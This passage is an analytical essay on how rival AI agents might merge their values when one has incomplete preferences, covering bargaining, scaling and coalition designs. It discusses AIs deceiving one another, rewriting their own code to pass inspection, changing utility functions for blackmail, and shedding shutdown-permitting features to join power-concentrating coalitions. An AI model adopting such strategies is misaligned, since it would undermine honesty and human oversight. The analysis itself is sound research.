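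Kurata and Nakamura call this spurious unanimity. They prove that when the parties' tastes are sufficiently diverse, the merged ranking can, under the principle, give weight to two parties' tastes only if those parties share the same exact probabilities. Sharing a range, as Ann and Bob do, is not enough. They therefore restrict the principle to choices on which the parties' tastes agree. Rival AIs may well hold different or imprecise beliefs. If so, even a merge-first procedure could not satisfy the unrestricted principle without ignoring one AI's tastes.

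A and B avoid this difficulty as long as they agree on the probabilities, because they then differ only in what they value, and no fact about the world makes one of them wrong. In their case, a ranking that breaches the support principle came from the completion and not from either party. Whether B should object depends on how it got its value of t. If B settled on 0.2 itself, with a clear view of the alternatives, then B now prefers Research, and the merged agent's preference is one that a party holds. If a formula or a rival supplied the 0.2, then neither party preferred the future that the merged agent will pursue.

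## Does the step favour the party that is already coherent?

Before a complete-first merger, Party A submits the utility function it already had, while someone picks a value of t, the weight on wilderness, for Party B. This gives A an advantage in some mergers, but in others B does better with an exchange rate than without one. The result depends on how the merger would otherwise have treated the gaps in B's preferences, who makes the offers, how the parties scale their utility functions, and who picks t.

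A gains whenever its score rises. B has no single score, so we can say that it gains or loses only if all the functions in its utility set agree. If they disagree, B can't rank the new result against the old one.

### Counting a gap as indifference

A merged agent could treat a party as indifferent wherever its preferences have a gap, and follow the other party's preference there. A's preference would then decide every pair that B leaves unranked, however slight that preference was. B doesn't rank Preserve, Research and Split against one another, so the merged agent would put them in A's order. B would have no more say even if it had supplied 99% of the resources, because its larger weight would multiply a difference of zero. Completing B's preferences can also leave the decision to A, because the completion rule that changes the fewest choices ties all three outcomes.

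An exchange rate lets B oppose A. With equal weights and t at 0.2, the merged agent chooses Research, although A prefers Preserve. B gains 6 points by its function at t = 0.2 but loses 6 by its function at t = 0.8. The completion helped B if B had an undiscovered true exchange rate near t = 0.2. Otherwise, B got an outcome that it doesn't rank above Preserve, which A would have chosen.

The benefit to B is clearer over several choices. Suppose the merged agent considers two proposals, and A gains 0.1 from each. The table shows how each proposal would change B's score.

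| Proposal | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up 3 wilderness for 2 knowledge | +1.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Give up 2 knowledge for 1 wilderness | −1.4 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Both | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.6 |

B has a gap about each proposal. If the merged agent treats these gaps as indifference, it accepts both proposals, and B loses 2 units of wilderness with nothing in return, which is a loss under every function. If a completion gives B an exchange rate of t = 0.5, B's loss of 0.5 from each proposal outweighs A's gain of 0.1, and the merged agent rejects both. With any t in its range, B would object to at least one proposal. A completion can therefore protect preferences that B already held. The merged agent could also protect them without a completion by judging the two proposals together, since B firmly prefers rejecting both to accepting both.

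### Losing a veto

The economist Truman Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), removed the completeness condition from a standard theory of choice and added an inertia assumption, under which an agent leaves its status quo only for an alternative it prefers. Bewley wanted to make precise Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they don't. But an agent that is unsure of its exchange rates can follow the same rule.

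Suppose B would have 3 units of wilderness and 3 of knowledge if it refused to merge. Refusing then scores 3 under every t. A makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, which can be a lottery. B won't accept Preserve outright, because it scores only 2 at t = 0.2. If A offers Preserve with probability p and Research otherwise, B's most demanding function requires

2p + 8(1 − p) ≥ 3, so p ≤ 5/6.

A's best offer therefore gives A a score of 5 × 5/6 + 1 × 1/6, or about 4.33. Using Split instead of Research would lower A's score more for the same gain to B. Moving one percentage point of probability from Preserve to Research lowers A's score by 0.04 and raises B's score at t = 0.2 by 0.06, while moving it to Split lowers A's score by 0.02 and raises B's by only 0.02.

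If someone completes B's preferences first, A's offer has to satisfy only one function.

| B's preferences | Highest chance of Preserve that B accepts | A's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps intact | 83% | 4.33 |
| t = 0.2 | 83% | 4.33 |
| t = 0.25 | 90% | 4.60 |
| t = 0.5 | 100% | 5 |
| t = 0.8 | 100% | 5 |

Completing B at 0.5 gives A everything it wants. More generally, when A makes the offer, no completion of B leaves A noticeably worse off, because an offer that satisfies every function in B's set also satisfies any one of them. At t = 0.2, B would be indifferent between A's best lottery and refusing, so A might have to add a tiny amount of extra Research to get B to accept.

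B doesn't rank Preserve against the lottery or against refusing, so we can't say that the completion made B worse off. But B is no longer assured that merging is an improvement under every one of its functions. At t = 0.2, Preserve is worth a third less to B than refusing.

The gaps protected B only because it also followed the inertia rule. If B accepted any offer it didn't rank below refusing, it would accept Preserve with its gaps intact, and A would get 5 without a completion. A party that wants the veto must therefore adopt the rule and convince its rival that it will stick to it.

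Who makes the offer also matters. Suppose B makes it instead of A, and A accepts anything worth at least 2 to it, which means at least a 25% chance of Preserve. If t is below 0.5, B would offer exactly 25%, and A would get 2. If t is above 0.5, B would offer Preserve outright, and A would get 5. If B's gaps were left intact, B might offer any chance from 25% to 100%, so completing B could raise or lower A's score.

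B's veto can also block a merger that would have suited B. Suppose refusing is worth 3.5 to A and, under every t, 4.5 to B. A can get at most 3.33 from any lottery B would accept, so they don't merge. If B had a true t of 0.5 that it hadn't discovered, both parties would have missed a gain, because Preserve would have been worth 5 to each.

### Choosing a scale

Completing B's preferences does not settle how to scale its function against A's. One option is to rescale each function to run from 0 for War to 1 for its best outcome. This leads to Preserve for every t in B's range, because the more strongly B's completed function favours knowledge, the more the rescaling shrinks it. It divides A's scores by 5 for every t, but it divides B's by 5 at t = 0.5 and by 8 at t = 0.2, where Research scores 8. Research would win only if t were below 1/6.

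The parties could instead set the zero point at what each gets by refusing, because a failed negotiation need not lead to war. Suppose refusing is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. The table shows what the merged agent chooses under each convention, with the scores of Preserve and Research in brackets, higher score first.

| Value of t | Original scales | War = 0, best = 1 | Refusal = 0, best = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
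| 0.2 | Research (9 to 7) | Preserve (1.25 to 1.20) | Research (1.00 to 0.80) |
| 0.25 | Research (8.5 to 7.5) | Preserve (1.33 to 1.20) | Research (1.00 to 0.89) |
| 0.5 | Preserve (10 to 6) | Preserve (2.00 to 1.20) | Preserve (2.00 to 1.00) |

At t = 0.2, moving the zero point from refusal to War changes the result, just as moving t to 0.5 would. A party that bargains hard over its exchange rate and then accepts a standard-looking scale could lose everything it gained.

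Keeping B's gaps doesn't protect it from this. If we rescale every function in B's utility set to run from War to its best outcome, then add A's function to each, Preserve beats Research in every sum. The merged agent then ranks the two as A does, even though nobody has picked a value of t.

The merged agent's choice also depends on which outcomes are listed. Suppose someone adds a fifth outcome that produces 20 units of knowledge, is worth nothing to A, and is impossible to bring about. At t = 0.2 it scores 16 for B and becomes B's best outcome. Rescaling from War now gives Research a score of 0.5 for B instead of 1, which halves B's influence, and the merged agent prefers Preserve by 1.125 to 0.7. But B could do the same to A by adding an impossible outcome that A would love, so the effect does not depend on which party had gaps.

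### Who picks the exchange rate?

With equal weights on the original scales, A wants t to be above 0.3, so that the merged agent chooses Preserve. B has no such preference, because t determines here whether the merged agent chooses Preserve or Research, and B doesn't rank those. A therefore has a reason to argue for particular rules, units and questions, while B has no clear reason to resist them. A doesn't have to lie to benefit from this, and it may be the most important advantage of already being coherent.

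A small influence on B's answer could change the outcome. The dividing line, t = 0.3, is a rate of about 0.43 units of knowledge per unit of wilderness. Suppose B would answer a neutral question with a rate of 0.3, which makes t about 0.23 and leads to Research. If a different opening question doubled that rate, as it did for the people comparing the noise with the vinegar drink, t would rise to about 0.38 and lead to Preserve. Raising the rate by less than half would also lead to Preserve.

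A party with contradictory preferences is even easier to steer. The ornament shopper's preferences run in a circle, so a rival that controls the order of offers can keep her trading until she holds the box it wants her to have. A repaired ranking would help her, because she would stop trading once she had her top box. But the rival would then have a reason to influence which of the three nearest repairs she adopted.

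### Adopting the values that bargain best

B can also choose t purely for its effect on the bargain. When A made the offer, B got the same lottery with t = 0.2 as it did with its gaps intact. B could therefore adopt 0.2 and look fully coherent while getting much the same protection as a veto would give it.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that a highly capable AI might change its own utility function to become better at cooperating, bargaining, making promises and threats, and blackmailing others or resisting blackmail. For this to work, other agents must be able to observe at least part of the function.

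B gives up less than A would by making such a change. If A adopts a function that represents different preferences, it has to abandon some that it already holds. B's gaps let it adopt any t strictly between 0.2 and 0.8 and keep all its rankings. But the function B adopts for the negotiation may stay in force afterwards. With t at 0.2, a successor acting for B would treat one unit of knowledge as worth four of wilderness in every later choice, only because that rate had once helped B get a better offer.

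Ngo worries that bargaining over a merged utility function rewards deception, including self-deception. In one of his examples, an AI demands more cake because it gets very angry without it. The claim may start as a lie, but if the rival insists on inspecting the AI's code, the AI can rewrite itself so that it really does get angry, and then pass the inspection. Merging was supposed to avoid some of the problems Dai saw in trade, but if the parties have to report their own utility functions, unequal information causes trouble again before the merger.

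One reply is that each superintelligent AI could ignore its rival's reports, and even the rival's current code, and infer the rival's real utility function from simulations, historical knowledge and records of how developers trained it. Ngo doubts that this would be easy between equals, because an AI's skill at deception grows with its rival's skill at detecting it. The AI's behaviour when it was less intelligent might not help either, since a sincere change of values can look like better concealment.

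Another reply is that AIs could agree to reveal their inner workings to each other in a way both can verify. A commenter compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies alone. If a flock of geese set off one side's warning radar, its spies in the other country could report that no attack was under way.

These replies are reasonable if the party had a definite utility function before the negotiation, but much weaker if it had none. Suppose A studies B's entire history and correctly concludes that t could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. A can refute B if B claims that its real t is 0.1, but not if B claims 0.2. B can't refute A if A insists on 0.6 either, because both 0.2 and 0.6 fit the history. A perfect inspection of B's inner workings would reveal only the same range.

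The parties could try to verify the range instead of looking for a single number. Under the inertia rule, B has a reason to exaggerate the range. If B pretends that t could be as low as 0.1, Preserve scores only 1 under B's most demanding function. A can then offer at most a 75% chance of Preserve, and A's score falls from 4.33 to 4. Under each of B's real functions, this offer scores at least 0.5 more than refusing, so the exaggeration gives B a safety margin.

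Vierø (2021) proposes ways to measure how incomplete an agent's preferences are, and to elicit this information without giving the agent a reason to misreport it. Her measures distinguish incomplete tastes from incomplete beliefs, which would help if B were unsure about probabilities as well as exchange rates. In a merger, B's answer also affects the offer it receives, so the reward for honesty would have to outweigh what B could gain by exaggerating.

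### Pressure before the merger

A party may be under pressure to acquire a utility function before any rival makes it an offer. In a 2025 discussion with Ngo, a commenter argued that if agents with utility functions can merge easily, other agents have a reason to acquire utility functions too. They might do so to join the coalition that takes over the world, or to defend themselves against it. The commenter thought this risk extended to humans and AIs that share human values, who would probably make the change before they understood what their utility functions should be.

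This pressure falls more heavily on B, which has to hurry to settle questions it might have answered better after reflection, while A can wait for a good offer. The pressure could also push AIs to give up features that protect other people. As *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* points out, an AI that lets people shut it down or change how it works seems unable to merge with one that doesn't. An AI with Thornley's designed gap might therefore have to give up that gap to remain competitive. The list of unsolved problems in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) still includes the danger that AIs' ability to coordinate will concentrate resources and power.

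Ngo first replied that agents with explicit utility functions might not be competitive enough for this to matter, just as symbolic AI has not kept up with deep learning. He then gave some human examples that support the commenter. Companies come close to having an explicit goal, maximising shareholder value, and this helps them raise money and merge. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because the royal families' simple interests stood in for everyone else's messy ones. Ngo also imagined a small council that decides how the world handles very advanced AI. A dictatorship could join in exchange for a seat for its dictator, while a democracy might be torn over whether to give its current leader so much power.

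From these cases Ngo concluded that mergers depend more on legible goals, meaning goals that others can understand, than on maximising expected utility. A neural network might maximise expected utility in a way nobody can decipher, and an agent might have legible goals without having a utility function. His example of such an agent was a risk-averse money-maximiser, but another commenter pointed out that someone who maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth is risk-averse and still has a utility function. Ngo accepted the correction.

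Two functions are enough to record Party B's values, so a rival could read and check them almost as easily as A's. If Ngo is right about legibility, the gaps in B's values need not put it under much pressure, as long as the other agents accept a utility set. A party whose values nobody has managed to write down would face more pressure, even if those values were complete.

Asked why he was optimistic about resisting the pressure, Ngo gave three reasons:

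- The universe is very large, so there is a great deal of room for bargains that benefit everyone.
- Few existing agents would want much simpler goals, other things being equal, so they have a strong incentive to agree not to compete in this way.
- More powerful agents might go on spending some of their resources on the values of their weaker ancestors, to reduce conflict between generations. Ngo calls this the generational contract.

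The first reason persuades only some agents. An agent that values each additional galaxy as much as the last, as one commenter roughly did, will still want as many as it can get, even in a very large universe. The second reason describes a shared interest, but each agent could gain an advantage by simplifying its goals while the others held back, so any agreement to hold back would need enforcement.

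Ngo extends the third reason, arguing that agents could form many coalitions and have no obvious way to choose between them, but there is only one history. Every generation, human or AI, wants the next one to treat it well. Agents could therefore coordinate on coalitions that balance the interests of old and new members, even when the new members could do without the old. A merged successor that followed this arrangement would keep spending resources on B's values, but it would still need to know whether those values meant B's original range or the exchange rate B had adopted in order to merge.

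The commenter who doubted the first reason agreed that agents might not have to simplify their values to compete. An AI could keep humans alive and later give them back their resources. This goal is fairly simple, yet it indirectly covers everything humans want, including what they have not yet worked out. Similarly, B could ask a successor to hold its share in trust until B had settled its exchange rate.

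A party like B may also have time to prepare. A commenter in *The fact that AIs will be able to coordinate well* argues that the ability to coordinate will improve gradually, so power should concentrate gradually and predictably instead of passing suddenly to a single merged agent. Another participant replies that gradual improvement could still end with AIs acting as one. Both can be right, and a slow start would give B longer to think about its values before it had to merge to stay competitive.

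Not every bargain requires a utility function, either. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes negotiations between two AIs without assuming that they maximise expected utility or can verify each other's source code. An agent like B could join such negotiations without filling the gaps in its values. It would be excluded only from mergers in which the other party insisted on a single utility function.

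## Must the merged agent have a single utility function at all?

A party may insist on a single utility function because it wants something it can check, but it can also argue that efficiency requires one. A merger is efficient if no other arrangement would give one party more without giving the other less. When both parties have utility functions, every efficient merger maximises some weighted sum of them, so a successor that does anything else is inefficient.

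### The geometry of the argument

Suppose Party B has completed its preferences at t = 0.2. We can plot each plan the successor might follow as a point, with A's expected score on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. Preserve is at (5, 2), Research is at (1, 8), and Split is at (3, 4).

The successor can also choose between plans by lottery. A coin flip between two plans lies halfway along the straight line between their points, and other odds give other points on the line. With lotteries included, the options fill a region with no dents. The coin flip between Preserve and Research is 3 across and 5 up, directly above Split, so choosing Split instead would give B one point less and A no more.

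We can draw a straight line through any efficient point so that the whole region lies on one side of it. The slope of the line gives the weights. The line along the edge from Preserve to Research gives A a weight of 0.6 and B 0.4. With these weights, Preserve, Research and every lottery between them score 3.8, while Split scores 3.4.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves the general result. Caspar Oesterheld similarly argues that distant civilisations cooperating with each other get the full gains from trade only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions.

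### What the argument takes for granted

The drawing gives B a single height for each plan, so it assumes that B has one utility function. B's actual preferences need two heights, one for each end of its range, but the argument also works in three dimensions. As with B's advance commitments to trades, an efficient successor will act as if B had some single value of t.

But B doesn't have to name an exchange rate before the merger, because an efficient plan often fits many rates. For example, with equal weights on the original scales, choosing Preserve fits every t from 0.3 to 0.8.

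The parties may also disagree about facts. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises the equally weighted sum will cut it in half. But both would prefer a robot that gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 instead of 20. No robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake can follow this plan. The plan maximises a weighted sum only if we score it in advance, using each person's own beliefs.

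Dai originally suggested averaging the AIs' beliefs along with their utility functions. His *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* shows how that can go wrong. Two AIs find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 to each, and each try at the combination uses up something worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure of its own guess, but the guesses differ. Alone, each expects 2.7 from trying. A merged AI with averaged beliefs gives each guess a 45% chance, so it expects only 1.35 from a try and leaves the safe shut. Neither AI would therefore agree to the merger.

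### Two AIs that each need 60% of the universe

Dai's other example does not depend on beliefs. One AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each scores 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite object, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, either by fighting a destructive war or by converting half the universe each.

Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI could merge into a successor that would have a 96% chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it tried, and a 95% chance of reaching the staple goal. If the successor maximises an equally weighted sum of the two goals, it will always make paperclips. The staple AI predicts this and refuses to merge. It would accept a successor that tossed a coin between the two plans, which would give the staple goal a 47.5% chance. But the coin toss has a weighted sum of 0.955, which is lower than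 the 0.96 for making paperclips. No utility function can rank a lottery above both of its possible results, so no successor with a single utility function would prefer to toss the coin. Dai concluded that we should not expect AIs to stay within standard decision theory.

A near-even chance is appropriate only if the AIs are about equally powerful. An AI with a 30% chance of winning a war might accept any chance above 30%.

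The example is consistent with the geometry, because the coin toss lies on the straight edge between the two plans. If we shift the weights to about 49.7% for paperclips and 50.3% for staples, both plans and every lottery between them score the same. The toss then maximizes the weighted sum, but so does making staples every time, so the parties have to agree on the odds separately and make the successor keep to them.

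Scott Garrabrant, whose work influenced Ngo, would give up the independence condition to allow for this kind of fairness. He imagines a couple who would choose Boston over Atlanta, mainly because Bob prefers Boston more strongly than Alice prefers Atlanta. They also have an 80% chance of moving to California, which would suit Bob very well. They agree to go to Atlanta if the California move falls through, since the gamble already favored Bob. A critic replies that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, leaving both better off, but Garrabrant's example assumes that he can't.

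### Tossing the coin first

The paperclip and staple AIs could toss the coin before they build the successor, then build one that maximises the winner's utility function. The successor would have a single utility function, and each AI would have had a chance of winning. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* uses a similar method, in which the machine generates a random number at the start, uses it to choose a policy and never switches to another.

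With a toss, Party B also doesn't have to coherentize. If B wins, its successor can keep B's whole utility set. Whoever wins, the parties don't need a common scale, but they give up the gains from compromise. On the two planets with different ores, the winner of an even toss would make 14 trillion of its favourite objects and the loser none, an average of 7 trillion each. The weighted sum gave them 10 trillion each.

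Ngo objects that whoever loses the toss has a strong incentive to break the deal. This is a serious problem if the handover takes time or the loser still has allies, but not if both parties have already handed everything to a mechanism they have inspected, because the loser then has nothing left to fight with.

The objection also weakens the efficiency argument, which needs lotteries to fill the dents in the region. If the parties can't rely on the loser to honour a lottery, no available option is better for every party than Split. Split is then efficient, but no set of weights would lead the successor to choose it.

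One commenter replied to Ngo that realistic agents will rarely need the coin flip. If each extra unit is worth less to a party than the last, the edge of the region is curved, and a weighted sum can pick a compromise directly. For example, the robot with equal weights cuts Alice and Bob's cake because the two halves are worth 40 in total, while giving one of them the whole cake is worth only 30.

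Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. If each spouse makes some of the decisions, their choices will sometimes clash, which is inefficient. One spouse could instead make every decision, taking the other's interests into account, but few people would trust a partner with that much power. Countries accept the inefficiency of democracy for similar reasons. His point is strongest when the parties cannot inspect each other well enough to build a successor that both trust.

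### Four ways to limit coherentizing

If A and B do not give their successor a single utility function, they need to give it another way to make decisions. The table shows how four procedures treat B's preferences.

| Procedure | Keeps B's rankings? | Keeps B's gaps? | Would B endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act only where all completions agree | Yes | Yes | Probably, if B can accept the default |
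| Settle an exchange rate only when a decision forces it | Yes | Until a decision closes them | Yes, if B gives the answers |
| Let B write a completion and revise it later | Yes | No, but B can reopen them | Yes, if B has seen the alternatives |
| Keep A and B as separate voices | Yes, in B's own voice | Yes, if B doesn't have to submit numbers | Depends on how they share decisions |

### Acting only where all completions agree

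*AI Agents and Hard Choices* sketches an agent with several reward models, each of which weighs the agent's objectives slightly differently. The models work like B's utility set, and the agent treats a choice as hard when the models conflict. According to the paper, this design would probably be slower and more expensive than using one model.

Someone still has to decide which models to include. If B's range ran from t = 0 to t = 1, the successor could not rank a vast gain in wilderness against a trivial loss of knowledge, although B can.

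The procedure also needs a default for hard choices. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* considers three options: ask a person, pick at random, or let the AI revise its own objectives. A self-driving car doesn't have time to ask its passenger about every hard choice. An AI that revises its objectives may drift from what people wanted, and its decisions may become harder to explain. After a merger, the successor can ask B only if the parties arranged for some version of B to survive.

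If the default is to do nothing, the successor misses gains, such as the 3 extra units of wilderness that the pair of offers would together give B. A successor that compares whole plans, as *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* recommends, can avoid missing these gains when it knows which offers are coming.

A successor that acts only where the nearest repairs of a party's preferences agree gives less help to a party whose preferences are contradictory. The three nearest repairs of the ornament shopper's preferences disagree about every pair of boxes, so this successor would never choose a box for her.

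### Settling an exchange rate when a decision forces it

The successor could instead keep B's utility set and ask B to narrow it only when a decision depends on the answer. This leaves B free for longer, and B may come to understand its values better in the meantime. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) studies agents who are unsure how to weigh one value against another and can examine their options and values more closely. Sometimes they find a version of an option that is at least as good on every value and better on one. B might realise, for instance, that decades of observations from an undisturbed wetland would count as knowledge, and find a form of Preserve that beats Research on both values. B would then not need an exchange rate between them. The paper proves that this happens with positive probability if the agent's uncertainty leaves room for such an option, but that probability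 may be too small for B to expect to find one.

The order of the decisions can affect the result. Suppose the merged agent, with equal weights, has to choose between Preserve and Research at site X and between Research and Split at site Y. If site X comes up first and B picks Research, then t is at most 0.3, and the successor must choose Research at site Y too. If site Y comes up first and B picks Split, then t is at least 0.4, and the successor must choose Preserve at site X.

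B could ask the successor to treat each answer as settling only that one choice. But the successor might then choose Research at the first site and Split at the second, for a total of 18 − 10t. Preserve at the first and Research at the second would have scored 16, which is better at every t above 0.2 and equal at 0.2. The successor risks this kind of loss unless it lets early answers limit later ones.

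The form of the questions matters too. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to an AI assistant, because she may choose differently when the same options come up again. If the assistant also underestimates its uncertainty about what she wants, it has less reason to defer to her. A successor that makes B pick an option every time might therefore conclude that B's answers aren't worth asking for. Letting B answer "I can't rank these" removes that source of confusion.

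### Letting each party revise its own completion

If the successor has to act quickly, B could write a completion at the start and keep the right to change it. A party may have to make some revisions as it learns. *Coalitional agency*, an earlier post by Ngo, describes a medieval believer whose highest goal is for his soul to reach heaven. If he later decides that souls and heaven don't exist, he can drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while he is alive. If he could not change the goal, he would have to act on increasingly elaborate theories about what would matter if God existed.

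But revision can't undo what the successor has already done. If it builds over the wilderness while B's t is 0.2, raising t to 0.8 will not restore the site. Choosing Preserve first would leave B more room to change its mind, though it would also favour A, which already wanted Preserve.

Frequent revision can also waste resources. At t = 0.2, B gains by trading 4 units of wilderness for 2 of knowledge. If B then moves to t = 0.8, it gains by trading those 2 units of knowledge for 1 of wilderness. B has now lost 3 units of wilderness overall, although each trade looked good at the time. Thornley's policy for agents with gaps would prevent this, because a successor following it would refuse the second trade.

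A also has reason to worry, because B could use each revision to reopen the bargain. To prevent this, the parties could permanently fix their scales and weights and confine B's revisions to its original range. But with equal weights, B could still switch the successor from Preserve to Research by moving t below 0.3, so A would probably want compensation for accepting the clause.

### Keeping the parties as separate voices

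In 2025 Ngo proposed coalitional agency, a theory that describes an agent as a group of smaller agents that cooperate and compete. On this theory, A and B would remain distinct inside their successor. They can't foresee every choice it will face, so they would bargain over how it makes decisions. They might each control certain kinds of decision, take turns at random, or vote. Ngo prefers procedures that give no one a reason to lie, such as letting one party cut a cake and the other choose a piece.

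When two parties divide goods by having one cut and the other choose, a party with an exchange rate can secure half in either role, but a party with gaps can't always do so as the chooser. Suppose A and B have to share 10 nature reserves and 10 laboratories, where each reserve provides one unit of wilderness and each laboratory one unit of knowledge. The whole collection is worth 10 to B at every t. If A puts all the reserves in one pile and all the laboratories in the other, B can't rank the piles, and whichever it takes is worth only 2 according to one of its functions. If B cuts, it can put five of each in both piles and be sure of exactly half. That cut is wasteful, though, because A values wilderness far more than knowledge and would gladly trade laboratories for reserves.

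Ngo suggests settling disagreements about values by random ballot, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. B only has to name a favourite, and two voices with opposed favourites can both gain by switching their votes to a compromise. It also works for the ornament shopper. If her three nearest repairs each had a vote, each box would win a third of the time. But voices that bargain over their votes have a reason to start with extreme demands, so that the others will offer them something to give way.

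*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) develops a mathematical theory of such coalitions. Each member assigns a probability to every outcome, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that probability. If the coalition averages the probabilities, which amounts to choosing a member at random to decide, no one can gain without someone else losing. If it instead multiplies them, after adjusting for each member's weight, everyone can gain if there are at least three outcomes, although for some groups no choice of weights benefits every member.

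Suppose two members each give a compromise a probability of 60%, their own project almost 40% and the other's project 0.01%. Averaging these probabilities gives the compromise 60% and each project 20%, which both members find much worse than acting alone. Multiplying them with equal weights gives the compromise about 98%, and both members do better than they would alone.

This gain depends on the members picking outcomes at random, according to their own probabilities, when they act alone. A member that maximised the same utility would choose the compromise every time without joining a coalition. The members also have to assign a number to every outcome, so B would still have to coherentize to join a coalition of this kind.

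A coalition can also decay. *Coalitional agency* compares this to how large organisations become dysfunctional as the boundaries between their parts break down. To counter this, the members could keep strictly to separate areas or reorganise from time to time, but they may not trust a reorganisation imposed from above.

The members' agreements also have to bind their later, much more capable selves, which may be worse off keeping old promises. *Coalitional agency* suggests that an agent might keep its earlier self's promises because it wants its later selves to keep the ones it makes. Ngo calls these ideas speculative and leaves open whether the arrangement would be stable. If it isn't, B will influence the successor only as long as the more powerful members allow it.
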